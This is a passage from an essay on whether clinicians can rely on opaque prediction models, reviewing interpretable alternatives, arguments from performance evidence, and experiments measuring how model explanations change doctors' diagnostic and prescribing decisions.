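> share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × size of the model

The size might be the number of rules, in which case λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point. Solving such problems exactly can take a great deal of computing, but a method called CORELS needed less than a minute for data from one Florida county. It produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, the rules are as accurate as COMPAS. Similar methods can find the best whole-number points for a score, which she says tends to work better than rounding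 the weights of a logistic regression.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that buyers can pay for an opaque model and gain nothing from its opacity, but it doesn't test machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that its formula would probably be readable if the company published it. She adds that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict rearrest about equally well, perhaps because rearrest is hard to predict by any method. The same may be true of remission from depression. She acknowledges that some high-stakes tasks might need a black box, but says she has not come across such a task.

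Results are mixed on whether complex models outperform simpler ones on tabular clinical data. The hospital system in New York lost almost no performance when it replaced 500 trees with a logistic regression, while in the pneumonia project neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression. In *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025) find that complex models for predicting severe infections, trained on thousands of patients, often have no better sensitivity and specificity than classical models trained on far fewer. They call this the "accuracy paradox". They suspect that the data explain it, because large datasets tend to consist of billing codes and routine laboratory results, while small ones that researchers compile by hand include details such as catheters and recent operations.

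Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a deep-learning model that uses routine laboratory results and earlier colonisation with the yeast *Candida* to distinguish candidemia, a bloodstream infection with *Candida*, from bacterial infection. Across more than 12,000 bloodstream infections, it had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 58%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had candidemia, the model would flag 70 of them and 378 of the others, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. Giacobbe and colleagues say that classical models using known risk factors do about as well. But those models used different features in different patients, so the comparison doesn't show how well a simple model would have done with the same laboratory results. They also cite a study of urinary infections in which machine-learning models predicted resistance to four antibiotics better than logistic regression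 did.

The argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy is weaker for images. Grote notes that the first studies in which programs matched specialists at diagnosing from images all used deep learning, and he doubts that decision trees could replace it there. He therefore distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a regression or a decision tree, from a moderate form that builds readable parts into a neural network. One such network assesses lesions on mammograms by comparing them with typical cases, using regions that radiologists have marked. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Grote points out that nobody knows how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, so any accuracy lost to interpretability can't be measured. He also finds it hard to distinguish a heat map built into a network's last layers from one that a developer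 adds later.

Specialists disagree as well. *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (Nittas, Ormond and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 experts, most of whom worked in research. Several thought doctors would need explanations before they trusted a model, but two considered explainability overrated and believed that it always reduces performance.

How much accuracy is worth giving up for an interpretable model depends on how doctors use it, so inspecting the models cannot settle the question. Suppose an opaque program classifies 90% of patients correctly and a readable one 87%. If doctors notice and correct a third of the readable program's mistakes and none of the opaque program's, they end up with errors in 8.7% of cases instead of 10%. If they correct only a fifth, the figure is 10.4% and the opaque program is better. This assumes that doctors never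 overrule a correct prediction, which is optimistic.

Rudin proposes two policies that don't require a general answer to whether clinicians may rely on a model that cannot be interpreted. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Under the other, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The second policy would place little burden on developers, although a bad result could embarrass them. Hospitals would also learn what they gain by accepting 200 features instead of three. If the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.65, few doctors would think the gain justifies the opacity.

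### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument for relying on performance evidence compares prediction models to drugs. Doctors rightly prescribe a treatment when good evidence shows that it works, even if nobody knows how. If a prediction model is like such a treatment in the relevant respects, a doctor may also rely on a model that nobody can interpret, provided good evidence shows that it performs well.

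The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for letting clinicians rely on models that cannot be interpreted in 2019. In a passage quoted in *“Just” Accuracy?*, he writes that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" are common in medicine. Lithium is the usual example, since psychiatrists have used it for decades to stabilise mood without knowing how it works. In Grote's summary, London argues that knowledge of causes in medicine is so incomplete that causal explanations often mislead, so researchers should evaluate models as they evaluate other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. *“Just” Accuracy?* nevertheless argues that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

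The history of breast cancer surgery gives this argument some support. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, which remove the breast, the muscle beneath it and nearby lymph nodes, because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads. The theory explained their decisions persuasively but was wrong, and trials later showed that less drastic operations gave patients the same chance of survival.

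Critics can point out that a psychiatrist knows which patients lithium helps, what dose to give, which blood levels are dangerous and which side effects to look for. But someone can know similar things about an opaque model, such as which patients it suits and how often its predictions come true. The premise about drugs therefore still holds, as long as "good evidence" includes all of this and not just a single AUC.

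The comparison between a model and a drug is harder to defend. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital's staff record their patients. Grote notes that performance can drop sharply even in another hospital in the same city. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many photographs unusable. Some models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

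The same could happen with the invented model of remission if a clinic recorded every drug a patient had stopped as a failure. A patient who gave up her first antidepressant after ten days might then get a prediction of 29% instead of 45%, although neither she nor the formula had changed. Drugs can also fail in new settings, because patients differ in age, other illnesses and willingness to take tablets. But doctors have long looked for such differences, whereas a change in how a clinic fills in a form may not seem medically important to anyone.

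Defenders of performance evidence can answer that the clinic should test the model on its own patients, which it can do without knowing how the model works. This works well for common kinds of patient. Among 200 people with a prediction of 29%, chance typically shifts the observed remission rate by about 3 percentage points, so an error of 16 points would be obvious. Among 20 people, chance shifts the rate by about 10 points, and the same error could easily go unnoticed. For a pregnant patient with a rare illness, the clinic may have no similar earlier patients to test the model on. Grote says that good average performance does not guarantee reliability in an individual case, and compares this to the difficulty of choosing treatment for one patient from the average result of a trial.

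Interpretable models share some of this difficulty. If the data included no pregnant patients, a doctor cannot tell from the formula whether it holds for them, but would at least see that pregnancy is not in the formula.

London's standard would also rule out most of the opaque models now on offer in psychiatry, and most of the interpretable ones. A randomised trial of a model tests whether patients fare better when their doctors use it. PETRUSHKA has been through such a trial, but most of the others lack even a sound test of their accuracy.

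### What makes a model reliable

Durán and Jongsma, whose 2021 paper Grote discusses, want more than good outcomes in a trial. They base trust on the process that produced and tested the model, and name four grounds for believing its results:

- verification and validation, which in a hospital would mean checking that the program computes what it should and testing it on new patients
- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results hold up when conditions change
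- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

They think transparency can help but is not enough to justify trust. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar view in a 2021 article that Nittas and colleagues cite. They called current approaches to explaining medical AI a "false hope" and recommended rigorous validation instead.

A doctor could ask her hospital about each of the four grounds, and the record of failures would probably be the hardest to obtain. Grote approves of the approach but finds it vague, because nobody has worked out what each ground requires of a medical model. He also objects to Durán and Jongsma's definition of reliability, under which a reliable model is more likely to be right than an unreliable one. By that definition, a program slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable.

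Many patients and doctors seem to think along these lines. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* reports 40 interviews with patients and physicians about a program that predicts survival with a mechanical heart pump. Their trust depended mainly on whether the estimates were accurate and valid, and they cared more about the quality and relevance of the training data ("source" explainability) than about how the algorithm computes ("functional" explainability). The clinicians who used CONCERN, by contrast, mostly judged it by whether its predictions matched their own judgment. People may give more orderly criteria for trust in an interview than they apply at work.

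Some decisions also have aims other than accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers programs that might help decide when further treatment is pointless. It suggests that greater accuracy could make up for opacity, but notes that lack of transparency is a major cause of disputes between families and hospitals over such decisions. A family who receives only a probability of death may go to court even if the probability is right.

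Grote compares the strategies by whether each helps ensure that a model works outside the place where it was developed, and whether each helps doctors make good decisions with the model.

| Strategy | Working in other places | Deciding well together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post hoc explanation | Exposes glaring faults but gives no view of the whole model | Heat maps show doctors where to look, not what to see, and may overload them |
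| Trials and other performance evidence | Essential, but results may not carry over to another hospital | Leaves the doctor little to do except defer |
| Interpretable design | May be more stable, at some possible cost in accuracy | Can resemble clinical reasoning, but no one has shown fewer errors |

Grote prefers interpretable design. If it does reduce accuracy, he says, the choice may depend on values, and he would rather have a model whose behaviour is stable and reasonably well understood than one that performs very well under some conditions and fails badly under others. That preference is sensible where both kinds of model exist. But researchers have to measure whether a model is stable, and Grote acknowledges that the advantages of interpretable design still need testing.

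### Doctors are partly opaque too

Defenders of opaque models often reply that doctors are opaque too. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes the human brain as a black box and notes how easily people rationalise their decisions afterwards. General practitioners sometimes act on a gut feeling, a quick judgement based on many small signs that they may be unable to list. If patients accept this from a doctor, it seems inconsistent to demand a full explanation from a program.

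The comparison weakens any demand for complete explanations and shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of accuracy. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. A hospital can easily check a model's record by running the model on 10,000 old cases overnight, but most doctors have never written down their predictions, so nobody knows how well calibrated those predictions are.

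Giacobbe and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison is incomplete. First, people reason in similar ways, so doctors can make an educated guess about how a colleague's intuition works, but they may be unable to do this with a machine. Expert clinicians might also easily recognise a model's mistakes, they add, even if it makes fewer than people do. They admit that this needs research. Similar reasoning can also be a weakness, since a colleague who thinks like the doctor may miss the same things. Second, an opaque model limits what a doctor can tell a patient, which makes it harder for them to decide together.

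*AI in Cardiac Imaging* mentions another difference between a colleague and a program, which is that a doctor can have a conversation with a colleague. She can ask him what he would say if the patient had a job, and she can test the same change in a program by altering an input. But she can also tell him that the patient's husband died last month, and he can take this into account even if he has never thought about bereavement and remission before. If the program has no input for bereavement, she can't add this information. She must then account for it herself, and to do that well she has to know what the program's prediction already takes into account.

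### Checking plausibility and fit

The argument for telling clinicians the key clinical features is that a doctor who relies on a model should be able to notice when its prediction is likely to be wrong for her patient. If she knows the main features, she can check whether they make medical sense and whether they describe this patient correctly. On this view, these two checks, together with good evidence that the model performs well, are enough for her to rely on it.

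In 2022, Brigden, Mitchell and colleagues held a workshop where 21 participants, including clinicians, patient representatives, developers and ethicists, discussed how much a doctor needs to know about a risk algorithm (*Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, 2023). They considered CanPredict, a formula that uses general practitioners' records to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of oesophageal cancer. Its inputs include age, smoking, body mass index, earlier illnesses and prescriptions for drugs that reduce stomach acid.

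A humanities researcher at the workshop proposed that doctors should be able to explain where the algorithm came from, which data and populations its developers used, what its main inputs are and what relative risk goes with each. The researcher hoped this would let clinicians and interested patients decide for themselves how much weight to give the result. Brigden and colleagues want doctors to understand enough to trust the tool and discuss results with confidence, but they find it unclear how much understanding is enough, especially of how the tool produces its estimates. Too much information could overwhelm doctors, and too little could undermine trust.

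The proposal fits CanPredict better than it fits a neural network. Another participant described CanPredict as transparent and "not a black box", so the participants were not deciding whether a few facts can make up for a calculation that nobody can follow. In some formulas, each input has a fixed effect. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a score for patients who carry a resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella*, in which chemotherapy or radiation multiplies the odds of a bloodstream infection by 3.07 and each additional colonised site multiplies them by 3.37. A doctor can learn these numbers and apply them to any of these patients, whereas with a neural network she might know only an input's average effect.

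Even so, CanPredict shows how useful the check of fit can be. Patients can buy acid-reducing drugs without a prescription, so the drugs may not appear in the general practitioner's record. A doctor who knows that prescriptions for these drugs raise the predicted risk can ask a patient with heartburn what he takes. If he has bought tablets at the pharmacy for years, the model's estimate of his risk is probably too low. She can discover this by knowing only how one input affects the prediction, and she could not have discovered it from validation figures, however good.

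Checking whether a model's associations are plausible is less dependable. Giacobbe and colleagues say a strange association can point to a fault in the data. In a famous case, asthma appeared to protect patients against death from pneumonia. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the lungs. She believes even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this. But doctors are good at finding medical reasons for whatever they see, and could find one whether a model treated severe depression as lowering or raising the chance of remission.

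Real predictors can also look implausible. None of the infection specialists who wrote with Giacobbe could predict candidemia from a platelet count and other routine results, yet the model extracted some information from those results. One expert told Nittas and colleagues that it would be very difficult to convince a physician of an "out-of-the-box" prediction from a black box. Similarly, Grote writes that if a program highlights an unexpected region of an image, a doctor can't easily tell whether it is an artefact or a pattern that people have so far missed.

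Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of a model's 100 important features are artefacts, and that doctors reject any feature they find implausible. If they find 4 of the artefacts and 18 of the 90 genuine predictors implausible, they reject 18 sound features and still accept 6 artefacts. An implausible feature is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, for example by checking whether it still predicts the outcome in another hospital. The people who select and monitor the model should do this, because otherwise each doctor would repeat the same judgement with less information. Only the treating doctor can check whether the recorded features fit the patient in front of her.

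### When the doctor disagrees with the prediction

Suppose the doctor has met the patient several times and would have put the patient's chance of remission at 50%, while the program puts it at 29%. If she averages the two and gets about 40%, she treats them as equally reliable without knowing whether they are. It makes more sense for her to ask why the estimates differ.

The doctor may have information that isn't among the model's inputs, such as that the patient drinks heavily. If research on other patients has found that heavy drinking halves the odds of remission, applying that to the predicted 29% would give 17%. But the right figure may lie between the two, because the prediction may already include part of the effect of drinking through unemployment. Rudin says that with a black box it is very hard to judge how far outside information should move an estimate. A readable formula would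 not fully solve the problem, because the weight for unemployment doesn't show how much of it is due to alcohol. Finding that out would require data on drinking. A doctor who knows the main features can at least tell in which direction to adjust the estimate and roughly how far.

She may instead be unable to give a specific reason for her estimate. Her 50% could then reflect signs that aren't in any record, such as how the patient talks about the future, or her wish that a patient she likes will recover. Brigden and colleagues cite a review suggesting that general practitioners' gut feelings may reflect a sense that someone is generally unwell rather than at risk of cancer. Such a feeling is a good reason to examine a patient again, but a weaker reason to replace the model's probability with her own.

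How much harm each kind of error would do also matters. In a study that Brigden and colleagues describe, 157 general practitioners were reluctant to withhold a cancer referral when an algorithm showed a low risk, and more willing to change their minds when they had underestimated the risk. That caution is reasonable if an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed cancer. A choice between two antidepressants usually has no such safer option. If the program correctly recommends drug A and the doctor chooses drug B instead, the patient may lose several weeks to a treatment that doesn't help. The same may happen if the doctor follows a wrong recommendation.

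## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A doctor can harm her patient by rejecting a correct recommendation or following a wrong one, and explanations should help her avoid both. If the program shows that the 29% rests mainly on severe symptoms and a failed drug, she can accept the figure if both facts are correct, or question it if her patient took the "failed" drug for only ten days. Researchers can test whether doctors do this by giving them correct and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting the good decisions.

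Many studies measure whether clinicians like an explanation, feel they understand the model, or trust it, because these are easier to measure than the quality of their decisions. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, for example, nurses and physicians rated their own understanding without having to demonstrate it. Liking, understanding or trusting a model doesn't guarantee correct decisions. A doctor may like a chart but misread it. She may also understand a model well and distrust it for that reason, or distrust it but follow it anyway because she is busy.

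Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. How much clinicians say they trust a program can be a poor guide to how far they rely on it. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how far they relied on a program.

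### Why an explanation might help at all

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, judge an explanation only by the decisions people make with it. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who draws every possible conclusion from the information available. If R is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then:

> R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

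The two sides of the equation are equal because a program calculates the explanation from the features and the prediction. A chart showing that a failed drug lowered the model's prediction for a patient adds no fact about her that wasn't already in her record. The equation applies when the doctor has seen all of the model's inputs. If the doctor hasn't read the whole record, a list of key features may draw attention to something the doctor missed.

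Doctors can't keep 200 features in mind, so an explanation may help them use information they already have. It may also lead them to use that information less well, for instance by making them concentrate on the three features at the top of a chart. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring an explanation's "behavioral value", which is how much showing it changes the quality of people's actual decisions. They cite a recent meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI assistance did not significantly improve decisions.

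### What 170 physicians preferred in 2020

*Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator* (Diprose, Buist and colleagues, 2020), one of the earlier studies on physicians, surveyed them about an imaginary program that estimates the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, physicians saw the estimate presented in different ways, together with a recommendation such as discharging the patient. They reported whether they understood it, whether they could explain it to a patient and what they would do.

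Of the 170 physicians, 88% preferred results that came with an explanation, but the type of explanation made no difference to what they intended to do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that nobody asked the physicians how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and that most people will accept something useful if it seems to have no downside.

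Other researchers have mostly cited a different result from the survey, that physicians who understood the program better also trusted it more. Schwartz and colleagues summarise this by saying that physicians did not trust predictions whose logic they did not understand. The correlation doesn't show that explaining a program to sceptical physicians would make them trust it, since physicians who are comfortable with statistics might score high on both understanding and trust whatever the screen showed. The survey also measured only intentions, so it can't show whether it was good that they stayed the same, which depends on whether the program's advice is right.

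### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) varied this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. In August 2019 they recruited clinicians online, mainly through social media, and analysed the answers of 220 Americans who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each participant chose a drug for 17 fictional patients with depression. Five patients came without a recommendation. For the other 12, participants saw five drugs, one of them recommended above the rest, supposedly by a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations and made one in three wrong.

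Five experienced specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). A participant's score was the specialists' most common rating of the drug they chose. Someone who always took the top recommendation would have averaged 0.667. Participants averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them, so the recommendations did not improve their choices, despite being much more accurate.

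The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first was a placebo, with no information except that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The second highlighted four features of the patient's history. The third gave prescribers' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep.

| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
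| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Key features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the average score to 0.299, significantly below the score without any recommendation. When the researchers looked at each type of explanation separately, the fall was significant only when a wrong recommendation came with a list of key features. The list therefore failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but the experiment doesn't establish that it was more dangerous than giving no explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, the average score was 0.262 with key features and 0.298 with no explanation, which are too close for this experiment to separate. Over the study's mix of right and wrong recommendations, the averages were 0.352 and 0.362.

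Participants missed far more points by ignoring right recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. Following a right recommendation would have earned a full point each time, but right recommendations raised the average score by only about 0.03. Wrong ones lowered it by about 0.06, so the two effects nearly cancelled out when two in three recommendations were right. If each effect stayed the same size and the model were right nine times in ten, the average would rise from 0.357 to about 0.376. That gain is uncertain because the improvement from right recommendations was not statistically significant.

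Participants had some reason to ignore the program. Jacobs and colleagues told them that every recommendation came from a different model, so they could not learn from experience how reliable the recommendations were. The specialists' ratings are also a debatable standard, and no real patient took any of the drugs. The participants were mostly psychiatrists, and some of the gap between their scores and what the five specialists called a "fair" choice may be honest disagreement about drugs.

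### Explanations that should have exposed the mistake

A participant in that experiment might reasonably have argued that the wrong drug suited the patient. Two later studies used advice that an attentive clinician should have been able to recognise as wrong.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a random forest that helps decide whether a cancer patient with COVID-19 needs admission to hospital. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals judged ten fictional patients. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values and a plot showing the patient's score alongside the scores and actual outcomes of earlier patients.

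In each half, CORONET wrongly recommended sending one patient home. It predicts only how severe the COVID-19 is likely to be, and these patients needed admission because of their cancer or its treatment. One had a dangerous complication of chemotherapy he had received three days earlier. Fifteen of the 23 participants would have discharged the patient whose score came without an explanation, and 11 would have discharged the patient whose score came with one. The explanation may not have caused this difference, because the patients were different and everyone saw them in the same order.

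CORONET's bar chart could not have revealed the error directly, because it shows how the model's inputs affected the score and has no bar for anything else. To catch the error, a participant had to know what the model left out. As with the patient who drinks heavily, a plain statement of the model's scope ("does not consider complications of cancer treatment") might have helped more than the chart, but the researchers did not test one.

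Participants also decided faster when they agreed with the program. With explanations, the median was 38 seconds when they agreed and 84 when they disagreed, compared with 48 and 61 seconds without explanations. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that explanations reassure people who already agree and make the others think harder. But clinicians also tend to agree with the program and decide quickly when a case is easy. Many participants also rushed, and nine finished a questionnaire designed to take half an hour in less than 15 minutes.

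In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used explanations that did show the error. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that participants saw nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They assessed two patients without help, to measure their unaided accuracy, and one with a clinical consultation instead of a prediction. For the other six, they saw three predictions from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some participants also saw images highlighting what had influenced the model.

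Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's prediction with its explanation. Biased models lowered accuracy, and their explanations did not prevent this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some images clearly showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

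The clinicians may not have recognised what they were seeing. On a chest X-ray the ribs overlap the lungs, so colour over a rib can look like colour over the lung. An explanation in words ("this prediction is based on the patient's bones") might have been harder to overlook. The biases were also artificial, and clinicians who use one program for months may notice a recurring fault that six cases would not reveal. Still, this was a favourable test for explanations, because the images accurately showed a mistake that any clinician could have understood.

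### More recent experiments

Several later studies have separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. In one study described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the program's prediction. Adding a heat map explaining the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias, including this one.

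Nicolson and colleagues found much the same when nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Each assessed 65 images without help, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations as well. The explanations matched parts of the image to similar parts of scans from the training data, much as a sonographer might compare a scan to a 30-week foetus she has seen before. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, then to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not significant.

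To measure how far participants moved towards the model, the researchers used the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees that the model estimates 220 and settles on 213, they have moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model, a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 when participants saw predictions alone. With explanations it was 0.71, again not a significant change. Whether a high weight is good depends on whether the model or the sonographer is closer to the truth, so Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and resisted it when it was less accurate. They did so 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant difference either.

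Participants differed widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of the group would have done better by copying it. But sonographers normally measure the foetus rather than judge its age by eye, and with ten participants the study could have detected only a large effect of explanations.

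Explanations appeared to help more in a study of sleep recordings. Sleep specialists go through a night's recording and mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that are visible in the brain waves. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professional scorers do this by hand, with a black-box program, and with a transparent version of that program. The program's marks were shown either from the start or only when the scorer had finished and was reviewing the result. In the review step, scorers using the transparent version detected arousals about 30% better, by the median, than those using the black box.

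This is the most encouraging recent result for explanations, but it comes from eight people, and the researchers judged them by the same standard they had used to train the program. Scorers who moved closer to the program's marks would therefore tend to look more accurate. Besides attributing each mark to particular signals, the transparent version showed how confident the program was and the threshold at which it would mark an arousal. A scorer who sees that the program is barely above its threshold has a good reason to look again, even if she ignores the attributions. Of the 23 cancer professionals who tried CORONET, 22 had agreed before seeing it that it was important to know how uncertain a recommendation was, slightly more than wanted to know the features.

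In a consultation, it might also work for the doctor to estimate the patient's chance of remission before she looks at the 29%. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnosis that supports the opposite order. Suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis and barely helped those who had. The tasks differ in that a sleep scorer can simply add an arousal she missed, whereas a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis has to change her mind.

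The kind of explanation also affects clinicians' decisions. Kraft and colleagues describe a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024) that compared local explanations based on features with global ones based on typical examples. Radiologists who saw the local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the program's advice, mostly without being aware of its influence. Becoming more receptive without noticing it is a disadvantage when the program is wrong.

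The same caution applies to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which tested only correct advice. If a program is always right, anything that makes people agree with it raises their accuracy, including a confident tone or a larger font. An experiment has to include wrong advice to show that an explanation helps clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

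Barbu and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided which blood products to order before an operation. Explanations designed for clinicians produced higher acceptance, trust and usability scores than raw charts of Shapley values. This is good evidence that hospitals shouldn't paste a data scientist's chart into a clinical program. But greater acceptance improves decisions only if clinicians were rejecting good advice, and none of the three scores measures whether they ordered the right amount of blood.

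Explanations may help novices most. According to Kraft and colleagues, an earlier study found that less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. A general practitioner who treats depression occasionally might therefore benefit more from seeing the key features than a psychiatrist would, but she would also be less able to tell when those features are misleading.

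### Explanations written by a language model

Spitzer and colleagues ran one of the larger recent experiments. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI help. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

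The radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Part of this advantage may come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, but that left fewer cases and excluded some in which the advice made the most difference.

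Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors, but their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's only partly support this conclusion.

| The model's output | Little or no explanation | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
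| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

For the list, the percentages refer to the first diagnosis on it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning avoided wrong diagnoses much better than those who saw the list, but no better than those who saw almost no explanation. They also agreed with right diagnoses most often when the reasoning was wrong. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasoning should have made them agree less often. The percentages are rough, since the model reached a wrong diagnosis by reasoning in only four of the 20 cases, and the cases differ from one cell to another. But they fit the simpler account that reasoning made right diagnoses more convincing, whether or not it was sound.

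The results for the list are a reason to be wary of that format, even though it resembles a differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities that doctors draw up so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so radiologists stop looking for anything that isn't on it. The invented program, which ranks drugs by the chance of remission, might similarly keep a doctor from thinking of psychotherapy.

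GPT-4's written reasoning differs from the explanations in the other experiments. A chart of Shapley values describes the model, whereas GPT-4's text is mainly an argument about the patient. Lack and colleagues warn that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a radiologist can still make good use of it. If she reads that a lesion has a bright rim, she can check the scan, whereas the doctor with the 29% has no scan to check that figure against. The observation about the rim is useful even if it played no part in the model's calculation.

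Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that an explanation can raise trust merely by being present, even when its content is random. The radiologists' and psychiatrists' ratings in these experiments showed little sign of such an effect. In the radiology study, the groups rated the model's output about equally helpful, although the groups' accuracy differed by up to ten points. Jacobs and colleagues found that the type of explanation did not change how useful clinicians found the recommendations or how confident they were in their choices.

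### What clinicians say and what they do

Ratings like these are cheap to collect, and developers would save a lot of money if they predicted good decisions. Sometimes they do, as with the ten participants who estimated the length of a pregnancy. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to have become more accurate (the correlation between the rating and the change in error was −0.74). But *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, with and without lists of important features. Nicolson and colleagues report no correlation between how useful those doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

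Clinicians can be less accurate with the kind of help they prefer, or when they rate the help more highly. Most of the sleep scorers preferred to have the program's marks from the start, which was faster, but they counted arousals more accurately when they used the marks afterwards to review their work. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were very familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful and were more confident in their choices, yet they followed the recommendations less and chose worse drugs. Those who called themselves extremely familiar picked the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not familiar at all. Because clinicians rated their own familiarity, these differences may reflect confidence more than understanding of the models.

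Self-rated understanding has similar limits. Eighteen of the 23 professionals who tried CORONET found its chart of contributions easy to interpret. But 13 said their understanding of when and why the program goes wrong had not changed, and four said it had got worse. They could read the chart without knowing when to overrule the program, which they needed to know for the two patients it wrongly sent home.

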